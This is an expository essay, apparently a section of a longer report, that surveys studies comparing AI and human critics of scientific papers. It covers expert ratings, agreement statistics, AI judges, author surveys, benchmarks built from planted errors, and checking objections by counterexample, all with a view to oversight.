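A withdrawal notice or a replication can settle only objections about the particular error or claim it addresses. An expert who reads the paper, or the paper's authors, can judge every objection, including those about interpretation that no notice will settle. Their judgements are opinions, though, and two qualified people often disagree about the same objection.

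### 45 scientists and 2,960 objections

In the study by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 objections to 82 papers, each from a subfield the scientist knew. About half were faculty members, and the rest were institute or industry researchers, postdocs and doctoral students. The objections came from the journals' first-round reviews and from AI agents built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each agent could raise at most five objections to a paper.

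For each objection, the scientist first decided whether it was correct, meaning that the problem existed and the reviewer had stated it clearly. The scientist then scored each correct objection for significance: 2 if fixing the problem would meaningfully improve the paper, 1 if the point was minor, such as a typo, and 0 if the reviewer should have left it out. If the score was at least 1, the scientist also decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. Kim and colleagues call an objection "fully positive" if it is correct, scores 2 and has enough evidence. Finally, the scientist named the best and worst of the paper's human reviewers.

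| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human on the combined measure by about 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly nine points. The differences between the other two models and the top-rated human could easily be due to chance.

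GPT-5.2's lead comes almost entirely from significance. About 72% of its correct objections got the highest significance score, compared with about 57% of the top-rated human's (both figures are calculated from the table). But 13.8% of its objections were wrong, nearly twice the human's 7.7%. Authors and editors may accept more errors in exchange for more significant objections, because they can usually recognise and ignore the wrong ones. A judge who can't follow the paper may be misled by them, so correctness matters more in oversight than in ordinary peer review.

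The comparison has biases in both directions. The scientists picked the best human reviewer from a group of usually three, which favours the humans. The AI reviewers were limited to five objections, which probably favours them on percentage measures, since they could leave out their weaker points. Human reviews averaged 8.8 objections, and the top-rated humans received 544 fully positive ratings in total, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2. The AI reviewers were also told to support each objection with quotations, while the human reviewers wrote in any form they liked.

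The scientists knew which reviews were AI-written, at least by the end, because they answered a closing questionnaire about which AI reviewers had matched the best human. They judged that GPT-5.2 matched the best human in 48.6% of cases and matched or beat the worst human in 73.4%.

### How often experts agree

For 27 of the papers, a second scientist rated the same objections independently. The two agreed on whether an objection was correct in 85.8% of 908 cases. That sounds reassuring, but Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.28. It is defined as

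kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Both figures can hold because the scientists called most objections correct. Suppose two people who haven't read the paper each call 89% of objections correct at random. They will agree 0.89² + 0.11² = 80.4% of the time. The scientists called about 89% correct too, so their 85.8% is only a modest improvement on guessing:

kappa = (0.858 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.28

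The published figures imply that both scientists called 743 objections correct, both called 36 incorrect, and they disagreed on the other 129. When one scientist called an objection correct, the other agreed about 92% of the time, compared with only about 36% when one called it incorrect.

An expert's judgement that an objection is wrong is a weak label for counting false alarms, because a second expert would usually disagree. Some of these disagreements may arise because one expert remembers a passage the other overlooked, or knows a convention the other doesn't.

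Kim and colleagues prefer another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement when one answer is very common. AC1 for correctness was 0.82, which they describe as almost perfect agreement. It is high because the experts agreed that the large majority of objections were correct, while kappa is low because they seldom agreed on which ones were wrong. An overseer needs to identify the wrong ones, so kappa is more relevant here.

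Averages over hundreds of objections are more trustworthy than single ratings if the raters' mistakes are random, but averaging would not remove a shared prejudice for or against AI. The scientists agreed least about significance, the rating on which GPT-5.2 comes out ahead. They gave the same significance score only 59.9% of the time.

Verdicts on whole papers are noisy too. In the NeurIPS experiments of 2014 and 2021, two committees reviewed the same set of papers, about 10% of submissions. The second committee rejected 49.5% of the papers that the first accepted in the 2014 experiment, and 50.6% in the 2021 one. If each committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers, that figure would have been 75%, so the committees shared some standards. With an acceptance rate of a quarter, a figure of 50% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.33. This is close to the 0.28 for the scientists' ratings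 of single objections, so those ratings don't seem much more consistent than verdicts on whole papers.

### New objections and repeated ones

About 26% of the AI reviewers' objections matched nothing that any human reviewer of the same paper had raised, though the plausible range is 16% to 35%. The scientists rated these new objections correct about as often as the others, but rated them highly significant somewhat less often. They judged 48.1% of the new objections good by all three standards, so roughly one in eight of all the AI objections was both new and good.

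In one such case, GPT-5.2 reviewed a physics paper that used neural networks to calculate the quantum state of electrons in a solid. The text described a product of two determinants, one for each direction of electron spin, but the algorithm seemed to multiply the same determinant twice. The source code allowed more than one version, so readers could not tell which the authors had used, and no other reviewer, human or AI, had checked.

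The experts wrote 45 comments praising the AI reviewers' attention to statistics and methods, such as noticing that supposedly independent data points weren't independent. Kim and colleagues sorted the comments on weaknesses into 16 kinds. After ignorance of a field's norms, the most common were demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope (46 comments), claims that something was missing when the paper contained it (37), repetition among the three AI reviewers (28), and vague or long-winded criticism (24). A judge can check whether something is missing by searching the paper, but needs to know what the field normally expects to tell whether a demand is too harsh.

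After correction for the matcher's errors, 21% of pairs of objections from two different AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of the paper, compared with about 3% of pairs from two humans. This repetition matters for oversight because people naturally take agreement between two critics as confirmation.

Those percentages depend on how long the reviews are. If two reviewers make the same four objections, there are 16 pairs of objections, of which four match, or 25%. With nine identical objections each, nine of the 81 pairs match, or 11%. The AI reviewers averaged about four objections and the humans about nine, so the true difference is smaller than the sevenfold gap suggests. But 21% is still very high for lists of four.

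The reviewers' coverage of human objections gives a clearer picture. One AI reviewer raised about 27% of the objections that human reviewers had made, about the same as another human would (26%). Three AI reviewers together raised 46%. If the three had been independent, they would have raised about

1 − (1 − 0.27)³ = 61%

Some of the shortfall would occur with any three reviewers, because some faults are easier to notice than others. The rest probably occurs because the models tend to notice and miss the same things. When two AI critics raise the same objection, the second adds less confidence than a second human would.

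### PeerReview Bench

Repeating 469 hours of expert work for every new model would be far too expensive. Kim and colleagues therefore built PeerReview Bench, which has an AI judge rate the objections to 78 papers by the same three standards. Precision here counts the objections that the AI judge rates fully positive, and recall is the share of the human reviewers' fully positive objections that the critic also raises. F1 combines the two:

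F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives the scores for seven of the twelve models tested, with a limit of five objections. The last column shows how often the scientists in the main study rated each model's objections fully positive.

| Critic | Precision (AI judge) | Recall | F1 | Fully positive (scientists) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.5% | 38.4% | 50.9% | 53.1% |
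| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 50.5% | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.8% | 35.5% | 48.5% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 32.3% | 47.4% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 53.4% | 37.7% | 44.1% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6% | 13.9% | 22.6% | – |

The AI judge seems to be much more lenient than the scientists, at least towards some models. It rated 89% of GPT-5.2's objections fully positive, compared with 60% for the scientists. The benchmark uses slightly fewer papers than the main study, but that can hardly explain a 29-point gap. The judge ranked the three models in the same order as the scientists, so its scores may still be useful for comparing critics. But the scores, including GPT-5.4's 94%, are poor estimates of how many objections an expert would endorse.

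Kim and colleagues checked that AI judges agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, agreed with experts 87.9% of the time on whether an objection was correct. But a judge that called every objection correct would agree with an expert about 89% of the time, so this agreement is weaker support for using AI judges than it seems.

The low recall scores are weaker evidence of poor critique than they seem. A human reviewer raises only about a quarter of another human's objections, and a critic that raised only valid objections the human reviewers had missed would have a recall of zero. Recall here also doesn't measure the ability to find a fatal error. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lowest recall in the table, yet one call to the same model found 55% of the proof errors that Jayaram and colleagues took from the SPOT benchmark.

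### Claude against paid reviewers

Journal reviewers usually work unpaid and in a hurry, so an AI critic that outperforms them may not outperform careful experts. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) tried to set a stronger human baseline by using reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to read a full draft and write at least one and a half to two pages of suggestions before the authors send it to a journal. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high.

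The study covers 124 submissions from 2019 to 2026 and 134 human reviews of them. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice. In the "matched" condition, it received the human reviewers' instructions and no tools. In the "tuned" condition, it received a prompt written for the task and could search the web, which it did an average of 12.4 times per review.

GPT-5.5, from a different company, then compared the human and AI reviews of each paper. An AI judge can favour whichever text it reads first, so GPT-5.5 compared every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. No human review won overall when the judge read only the reviews. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the judge still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs when it also had the manuscript.

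An AI judge might also be biased towards AI writing. King and Worthington tested this by having Claude rewrite the human reviews in its own style while keeping their arguments. According to an article on the Chinese news site Sina, *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), the rewritten reviews still lost every comparison, and their average score fell from 5.93 to 5.87 out of 10. The AI reviews also won all 44 comparisons between reviews of similar length. In another 416 comparisons, Claude and GPT models took turns as reviewer and judge, and the AI reviews won more than 90% whichever model judged.

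These checks make it unlikely that style or length explains the result, but they don't rule out a preference for the kinds of points AI models tend to make. Kim and colleagues found that different models often raise the same objections, so GPT-5.5 may have rated Claude's points favourably partly because it would have made them itself. Rewriting the human reviews doesn't test for this, because it leaves their points unchanged.

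Human judges are a better check. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that three former editors of leading journals each compared the same ten pairs of reviews, without knowing that any were AI-written, and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. But ten pairs is a small sample. The editors also saw only the reviews and did not reread the papers, so they could judge which review seemed more thorough and useful but had little way of telling whether its objections were true.

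Sina also highlights that the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 more often (87%) than with one another (80%). GPT-5.5 always chose the AI review, so its agreement rate is simply how often the editors chose the AI review (26 of 30 cases). Three editors who each chose the AI review at random 87% of the time would agree with one another in about 77% of cases, so 80% shows hardly any shared view of which reviews were better.

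To test accuracy, King and Worthington had a model compare individual statements in the reviews with the manuscripts. It judged 15.9% of 956 statements from the human reviews to be wrong, compared with 5.5% of 1,039 from Claude's reviews in the matched condition. It found at least one wrong statement in 64.2% of the human reviews and 37.1% of Claude's. People rechecked 90 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 87. The other three had counted unfairly against Claude. The model also identified as wrong all 258 statements whose meaning the researchers had deliberately reversed.

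This appears to contradict Kim and colleagues, whose top-rated human reviewers were correct more often than any AI. But the two studies used different reviewers and models, and they measured different things. King and Worthington's check counts a statement as wrong only if the manuscript directly contradicts it, as when a reviewer complains that there are no robustness tests but Section 5 describes them. An objection can pass that check and still be mistaken. For example, GPT-5.2 complained that a particle physics paper left out details needed to reproduce it. That complaint would pass because the details were missing, but an expert considered it irrelevant. Claude's low error rate is therefore good evidence that it reads papers carefully, but much weaker evidence that its criticisms are sound.

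King and Worthington summarise two comparisons at medical journals that had conflicting results. Rajakumar and colleagues (2026) looked at 119 manuscripts from *BMJ Open* and found that the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. Zancanaro and colleagues (2026) had two editors of a cardiology journal rate reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews were AI-written. The editors rated the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

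Both results may well be right. The *BMJ Open* study compared the points that reviewers raised, while the cardiology study compared editors' impressions of whole reviews. Fluent, well-organised reviews can do well on the second measure but not the first. The studies also used different models and manuscripts, so it's impossible to say how much the choice of measure contributed to the difference in results. For testing oversight, the content of the objections is more useful to measure, and neither study, as summarised, established how many of the objections were true.

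### Authors as judges of their own papers

Authors can usually check an alleged bug in their own proof or code quickly. Jayaram and colleagues surveyed authors who had received a review from Google's Paper Assistant Tool before submitting to STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, or ICML, a machine learning conference. The tool reviewed papers for STOC in November 2025 and for ICML in January 2026.

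| Authors' answers | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Found the feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Found the feedback mostly or entirely grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Learned of a theoretical error that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Ran new experiments because of the review | – | 31% |

More than 90% of the authors found the feedback helpful, but only 56% to 65% found it mostly factual (second and third rows). An author can dismiss a false claim about their own proof in a few minutes and still be grateful that the review found one real error. One author wrote that the tool had found "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months", and fixing it meant changing and adding seven or eight pages of technical content. An overseer who can't tell the real bug from the false ones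 would get much less from the same review.

The tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, but the author survey received only 857 responses, equal to at most 18% of submissions. Respondents may not be typical, since authors have more reason to respond if the tool caught a serious error in their paper than if it raised mistaken objections. The resulting bias could be large. The percentages imply about 274 reports of substantial theoretical errors. If each came from a different paper and no other author had such an error to report, the tool found such errors in about 6% of submissions, far below the 35% among ICML respondents.

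Even 6% would be impressive. As with withdrawals, an author's admission is good evidence, and these authors were answering before submission, when they had much less to lose by admitting an error than after publication.

Authors are less reliable when they reject an objection. They may still have the blind spot that led to the error, or be too attached to the result, so some of the feedback they considered ungrounded may have been right. The survey also covered each review as a whole, so its answers can't be used to score individual objections. In a better test, authors would mark each objection as right, wrong or uncertain, and an outside expert would check a sample of those they rejected.

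### A press report on errors in medical studies

Some comparisons of AI with expert reviewers don't include expert judgement of the AI's objections. In November 2026 the Polish technology site Geekweek's *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?* reported that AI models had found 53% to 96% of the methodological errors in medical papers, compared with 27% for human reviewers. The article mentions *Science*, but its link leads to a preprint on the medical research server medRxiv by a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California.

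The human figure comes from the 2008 *BMJ* trial, which used 607 reviewers and three altered articles. Geekweek correctly reports that the researchers had planted the errors in these articles. The Russian science site N+1 instead says that the reviewers had identified the errors (Gomenyuk, 2026, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*), which would make the experts the source of the labels.

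Rust's team gave 15 models these articles and a second set based on randomised trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the errors overall and up to 99% in the newer papers. Two other AI models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored the reviews against a fixed answer key. The results therefore measure how well the models find planted errors, and no expert judged whether their other objections were right.

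## Papers with errors planted on purpose

Experts often disagree about whether an objection to a paper is right. An experimenter can avoid much of this disagreement by planting an error in a sound paper. The experimenter then knows what the error is and where it is, and can use the original paper as a matched control.

Using the original papers as a control helps separate detection of the planted errors from a general tendency to object. Suppose a critic objects to a passage in 60% of the altered papers and to the same passage in 20% of the originals. Only the 40-point difference is evidence that the critic noticed the errors. Without the originals, the critic would seem to have found 60% of the errors.

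### Errors written by a model

Xi and colleagues built the FLAWS benchmark from 623 papers accepted at ICML 2025. For every paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 separately listed the main claims and then rewrote one or more passages to undermine each claim. The researchers instructed the models to introduce conceptual flaws that fitted the surrounding text and that a reader could detect from the paper alone. Fresh copies of the model that had inserted each flaw then did most of the filtering.

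| Errors remaining | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| After removing invalid errors | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| After removing errors the model considered too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| After removing edits that didn't match the paper's text | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| After removing errors the model could find itself | 1,560 | 632 |
| After compiling the altered papers | 1,287 | 468 |

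The researchers kept one error per paper in each set, which left 713 paper-error pairs (448 from Gemini and 265 from GPT-5). They checked 59 errors from each model by hand and judged 53 of Gemini's and 57 of GPT-5's to be valid scientific errors. The others mostly restated an assumption or limitation that the paper already had. The models had removed only about 1% of their own errors as invalid, so at least Gemini's check was too lenient. A valid error doesn't necessarily break a central claim, which is what the errors were meant to do.

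When allowed to name up to ten excerpts that might contain the error, GPT-5 found 39.1% of the errors, DeepSeek Reasoner 35.2%, Grok 4 23.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 21.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.8%. These scores are low partly by design, because FLAWS includes an error only if the model that wrote it failed to find it. This probably hurt Gemini most, since it wrote 63% of the errors.

Nguyen and colleagues used two models from different companies. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected edits that looked like typos or didn't create a real error. In a manual check of 40 planted errors, 33 were valid, two were not errors and five were ambiguous. Invalid errors limit the recall a critic can reach. If that sample is typical and critics get no credit for the invalid ones, the best system's 71.6% recall means it found between 75% and 87% of the genuine errors, depending on how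 many of the ambiguous ones are genuine.

### Errors written by experts

Experts can plant errors that depend on knowledge of a field. In *SciReview*, each task starts with a research text by an expert. A specialist adds a few natural-looking errors and explains each one. The rules exclude unsupported falsehoods, changes that make the text incoherent, and mistakes that a quick lookup would expose. The builders then use several leading models to sort the errors by difficulty.

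GPT-5.4 had the highest average recall on SciReview, at 62%. But when any false alarm disqualified a run, GPT-5.4's score fell to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 45%. A judge who can't tell which objections are false would be better off with Gemini.

Recchia and colleagues built FindTheFlaws specifically for oversight research. It contains answers to difficult questions, not papers, and combines planted errors with mistakes that models made on their own.

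| Dataset | Subject | Size | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | Maths, science and finance | 95 questions | GPT-4 planted them, and the researchers revised them |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Advanced biology, chemistry and physics | 191 questions | GPT-4 drafted them, and experts rewrote most |
| Python650 | Competition programming | 648 problems, half with bugs | GPT-4 planted them |
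| Adversarial MedQA | Medical exam questions | 319 questions | GPT-4's own mistakes |
| CELS | Law, surgery and Lojban (an invented language) | 452 arguments | Mistakes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made while arguing for assigned answers |

Planting a good error takes effort, as GPQA Diamond Plus shows. The experts tried to make each flawed solution persuasive even to a non-expert who could search the web, while keeping the first wrong step clear to another expert. They changed 165 of GPT-4's 198 drafts and accepted the rest as written.

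Finding natural mistakes also takes a lot of work, and the labels are less certain. Two clinicians answered each MedQA question, taking a median of 29 minutes, and on 97 of the 319 questions neither chose the official answer. Recchia and colleagues marked those questions as unreliable and left them out of their main results.

Experts did better than the best model tested on some of these tasks, which makes those tasks suitable for sandwiching experiments. However, the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, so the experts may have lost their advantage since. Errors are also easier to locate in a short solution than in a long paper with code and supplementary files.

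### Damaging and harmless edits to the same paper

An experimenter can also compare a damaging edit with a harmless one, because any change to a paper may change the review. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) did this with 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing. They treated each paper as a chain in which results support conclusions and conclusions support a main finding. GPT-4o-mini then broke the chain in one of three ways:

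- It changed the finding, for example by turning a correlation into a cause or dropping a condition.
- It added a result to a conclusion that the experiments had never produced.
- It weakened or reversed a result so that the conclusion no longer followed.

This produced 391 damaged copies. For comparison, the researchers made 540 copies with harmless changes, such as British spelling, minor grammar mistakes or a different layout. Twelve automatic reviewers, most of them general-purpose models with a reviewing prompt, reviewed the originals and the copies. The researchers measured how much the edits changed each review's score, share of positive statements and attention to soundness. Damaging edits did not have a significantly different effect from harmless ones on any of these measures for any of the twelve reviewers.

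To check that the method could detect a good reviewer, Dycke and Gurevych simulated one. The simulated reviewer paraphrased its review of the original paper, and for damaged copies it also mentioned the flaw and lowered the score. The method detected this reaction easily, but paraphrases vary less than reviews written from scratch, so a real reviewer's reaction would be harder to detect. By a rough calculation, a study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The largest difference for a real system averaged 0.13. The results therefore rule out a strong reaction to broken logic but not a weak one.

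Some of the edits were also mild. One changed the claim that a model outperformed text-only baselines and earlier speech methods to say that it outperformed all existing models. A careful human reviewer might have objected to this without changing the score. Annotators judged that 90% of a sample of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, but agreed only weakly about which ones did.

Reviews varied a lot by chance. Depending on the system, reviews of an original and a harmlessly edited copy shared only 27% to 57% of their combined points. With only one review of each version, an experimenter could easily mistake this variation for a reaction to the planted error, so each version needs several reviews.

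Edits meant to preserve a paper's meaning may change it. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) describes an attempt to have models rewrite whole papers without changing their claims. None of the 28 rewrites passed the checks, because they changed hedges, weakened or strengthened claims of novelty, or confused planned work with completed work. The researchers then edited single paragraphs, but automated checks still made mistakes. A person reviewed 30 edits that one AI checker had accepted and another had rejected, and found 13 of them invalid.

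### Reviews that miss the flaw

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not received.

Critics can also mention the right part of a paper without noticing what is wrong with it. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026) analyses 1,445 AI reviews of 31 papers in which a figure contradicts the text. About 61% of the reviews mentioned the flawed figure, but only 47 (3.25%) identified the contradiction, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 37 of those. A scoring rule that credits location alone, like Xi and colleagues', could therefore greatly overstate how well a critic understands an error.

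### Changing one thing at a time

Planted errors are most useful for finding out what makes a critic better. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in their 30 preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were of four types (mathematics, numbers, citations and general problems) and three levels of severity. Mathematical errors could range from subtle, such as a wrong sign on a minor term, to blatant, such as an equation whose units make no sense. Each altered copy contained one error of each type, so that no copy had an unrealistic number of mistakes.

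The researchers gave three models either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of detailed instructions. The table shows the share of planted errors each model found.

| Model and prompt | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed | 53.3% | 72.2% |
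| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed | 37.3% | 51.1% |

The papers and errors were the same for both prompts, so the gains must come from the instructions or from random variation between runs. The detailed prompt had an even larger effect on Claude Code, an agent that can run programs. Given that prompt, the agent wrote and ran 21 Python scripts to check the astrophysics papers and found 61.0% of the errors. Given the one-sentence prompt, it wrote no scripts and found 28.8%.

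With the same design, looking up sources helped more in astrophysics than in machine learning. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, has to retrieve and read the papers a manuscript cites. It found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, probably because the models had already learned more of that field's literature. Claude Code could also have retrieved the cited papers but never did.

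These results also suggest that Dycke and Gurevych's conclusion is out of date for the best models. They tested models such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, whose reviews barely changed when a paper's logic was broken. GPT-5.5 found about 60% of the errors Zubeldia and colleagues planted, even when asked only for an ordinary referee report. The two tests are only loosely comparable, because many of the planted errors were wrong numbers or equations rather than faulty conclusions.

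### How planted errors differ from real ones

When researchers make a mistake early in a project, they usually carry it through the rest of the paper. A planted mistake, however, may contradict passages written from the correct version. If someone changes a score in a table but not in the discussion, a critic can spot the mismatch without understanding the study. To prevent this, Xi and colleagues let the models change several passages for a single error, and annotators found no superficial inconsistencies in the sample they checked.

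Planted errors can also be too easy to find. Litvak had to discard a first set because the models found nearly all of them. The later version also included errors made by deleting information, and all seven errors that every system missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of preregistration (a public plan made before the study) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures. No system flagged that the authors might have left out unfavourable results.

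Planted errors can still be hard for people to find. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. The difficulty depends largely on whoever builds the benchmark, who can add blatant errors or keep only errors that a strong model misses. A recall of 40% on one benchmark may therefore be a better result than 70% on another.

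Nguyen and colleagues found that local errors, such as a changed sign or subscript, were the hardest to find. Their best system caught 47.3% of small mathematical edits, compared with 83.3% of false claims and 85.2% of errors in experimental design or analysis. A benchmark made up mostly of local edits could therefore understate a critic's ability.

The mix of errors matters for the same reason. If four fifths of serious errors in real papers were small mathematical slips and the rest were experimental errors, these detection rates would give an overall recall of about 55%. If the proportions were reversed, it would be 78%. Litvak points out that nobody knows the actual mix in empirical papers, and planted the same number of errors in each paper, drawn from a list of 62 categories.

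Nguyen and colleagues also warn that models may plant the kinds of mistakes that other models notice easily. Zubeldia and colleagues' results allow a limited check, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 planted the errors in astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro planted those in machine learning papers. If models were especially good at finding their own errors, Gemini's recall should have risen the most between astrophysics and machine learning. With the detailed prompt, it rose by 14 percentage points, compared with 19 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20 for GPT-5.5. This is some evidence against models having an advantage on their own errors, but all three may still miss the same kinds of error that human experts would notice.

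### Whether scores on planted and natural errors agree

The best test would give the same critics planted and natural errors in similar papers, with the same matching rule. Existing scores come from tests that differ in all these respects. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 19.8% of the planted errors in FLAWS, 10.1% of the natural errors in SPOT and 39.2% of the errors in withdrawn preprints. Differences in matching rules and error selection could easily explain that whole range.

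Model rankings may be more consistent across benchmarks than scores are. Claude Opus 4.7 did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on Zubeldia and colleagues' planted errors, and also recovered more of the human reviewers' objections in Kim and colleagues' PeerReview Bench. But this compares only one pair of models, and human reviewers often object to things that aren't errors.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the same systems on planted errors and on their pairs of unaltered papers, one stronger and one weaker. The last column shows how often the system made more comments on the weaker paper, counting ties as half.

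| System | Planted errors found | Weaker paper got more comments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 83% |
| Single prompt with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.0% | 80% |
| Reviewer3 | 26.5% | 80% |
| coarse with Grok-4.1-Fast | 12.8% | 66% |

The systems rank in nearly the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them are very different. Reviewer3, a commercial system, found far fewer planted errors than OpenAIReview but was almost as good at telling strong papers from weak ones. It makes about seven comments per paper to OpenAIReview's 19, so it has fewer chances to mention a particular planted error. The comparison of unaltered papers measures general quality, so it can't show which system would find more natural errors.

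A detector that does well on one set of planted errors may do badly on another. A small detector trained by Tu and colleagues found 56.6% of the errors in test sections from PaperAudit-Bench, a collection of papers with errors planted by AI models. When Zubeldia and colleagues ran a larger detector from the same project on whole papers, it found 2.3% of their planted errors in astrophysics and 2.8% in machine learning. Part of the drop may come from the longer texts and a different matching procedure, but the detector had probably also learned patterns specific to its training data.

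*RTLReviewBench* (2026) directly compared how AI reviewers did on artificial and real bugs in code that describes the logic of chips. It found that testing on artificial bugs had hidden the reviewers' failures to catch real ones, and it recommends using real defects where possible. Bugs in chip code are different from errors in papers, but this result is a good reason not to treat recall on planted errors as an estimate of recall on real ones.

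Planted errors remain the easiest way to compare prompts, tools and models under controlled conditions, but corrected preprints offer another. When authors post a corrected version, an experimenter could undo any unrelated changes and test whether a critic objects to the faulty passage but not to its correction. The experimenter could then plant an error in the corrected version to compare natural and planted errors in the same paper.

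## Checking an objection directly by proof, counterexample or re-run

Some objections come with evidence that a judge can test straight away, so they don't need a label from a withdrawal, replication, expert rating or planted error. If a critic claims that a lemma fails when n = 2 and works through that case, the judge only has to repeat the calculation. An experimenter could ask for objections in this form and count each one as correct if its check succeeds, without waiting to see whether the authors withdraw the paper.

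In mathematics, the critic can give a counterexample to a theorem, or a proof that a computer can verify. In empirical work, it can re-run the paper's code or reanalyse its data and report a different number. In both cases, confirming the problem should be much easier than finding it.

### Counterexamples to published theorems

A claim about every number is false if it fails for one. The claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every positive whole number n fails when n is 40, because the expression then equals 1,681, which is 41 × 41. It holds for every n from 1 to 39, so someone who tries a few values will probably believe it. A judge can confirm the counterexample with a calculator, without knowing why the first 39 cases work.

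Mathematicians can often check a reported flaw in a paper quickly. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, estimates that verifying a worked counterexample takes a few minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. He had AI check a few dozen published papers in his own research areas. It reported a mistake in five of them, and all five were real. Five cases are few, so the AI's true precision could be as low as about 50%. He also doesn't know how many mistakes it missed in the other papers.

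One of the five was his own 2023 paper. ChatGPT reported that the proof of one theorem described some of the functions incorrectly, but that the theorem still seemed to hold. His co-author had pointed out the same problem a few months earlier. An error that the authors know about but have not published is an unusually good label, because the critic can't have taken it from a published source. The case also shows that "this proof is wrong" and "this theorem is false" are separate objections, and a counterexample to one step of a proof establishes only the first.

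In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes a much larger search. For MathArena, he and four colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from arXiv papers and look for explicit counterexamples. After a verification step, each counterexample was graded for severity.

| Result | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
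|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Edge case: the intent is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 27.90% | 21.90% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The model found at least one counterexample in 64% of the earlier papers, but many of the theorems it refuted were false only technically, as when an author forgets to exclude zero. A counterexample proves that a statement is false, but someone still has to judge whether the mistake is important. Gehrunger doesn't say in the post whether people or models did the verification and severity grading.

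Minor or major errors affected 36% of the earlier papers. This is close to a human estimate in the mathematician Bernstein's collection of flawed proofs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport read 51 of George Bergman's reviews for *Math Reviews* and judged that Bergman had found an error in exactly a third of the papers. The errors Bergman found included incorrect statements within proofs, while GPT-6.1 Sol looked only for counterexamples to the main theorems, so the similarity may be a coincidence. An earlier automated search, *From Euler to Today* (2025), found mistakes in Leonhard Euler's work.

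Major errors fell from 5.95% of papers (39 papers) to 1.46% (two papers). With only two cases, the true rate for the later period could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 5%. The share of papers with a counterexample of any severity fell from 64% to 39%, a drop far too large to be due to chance.

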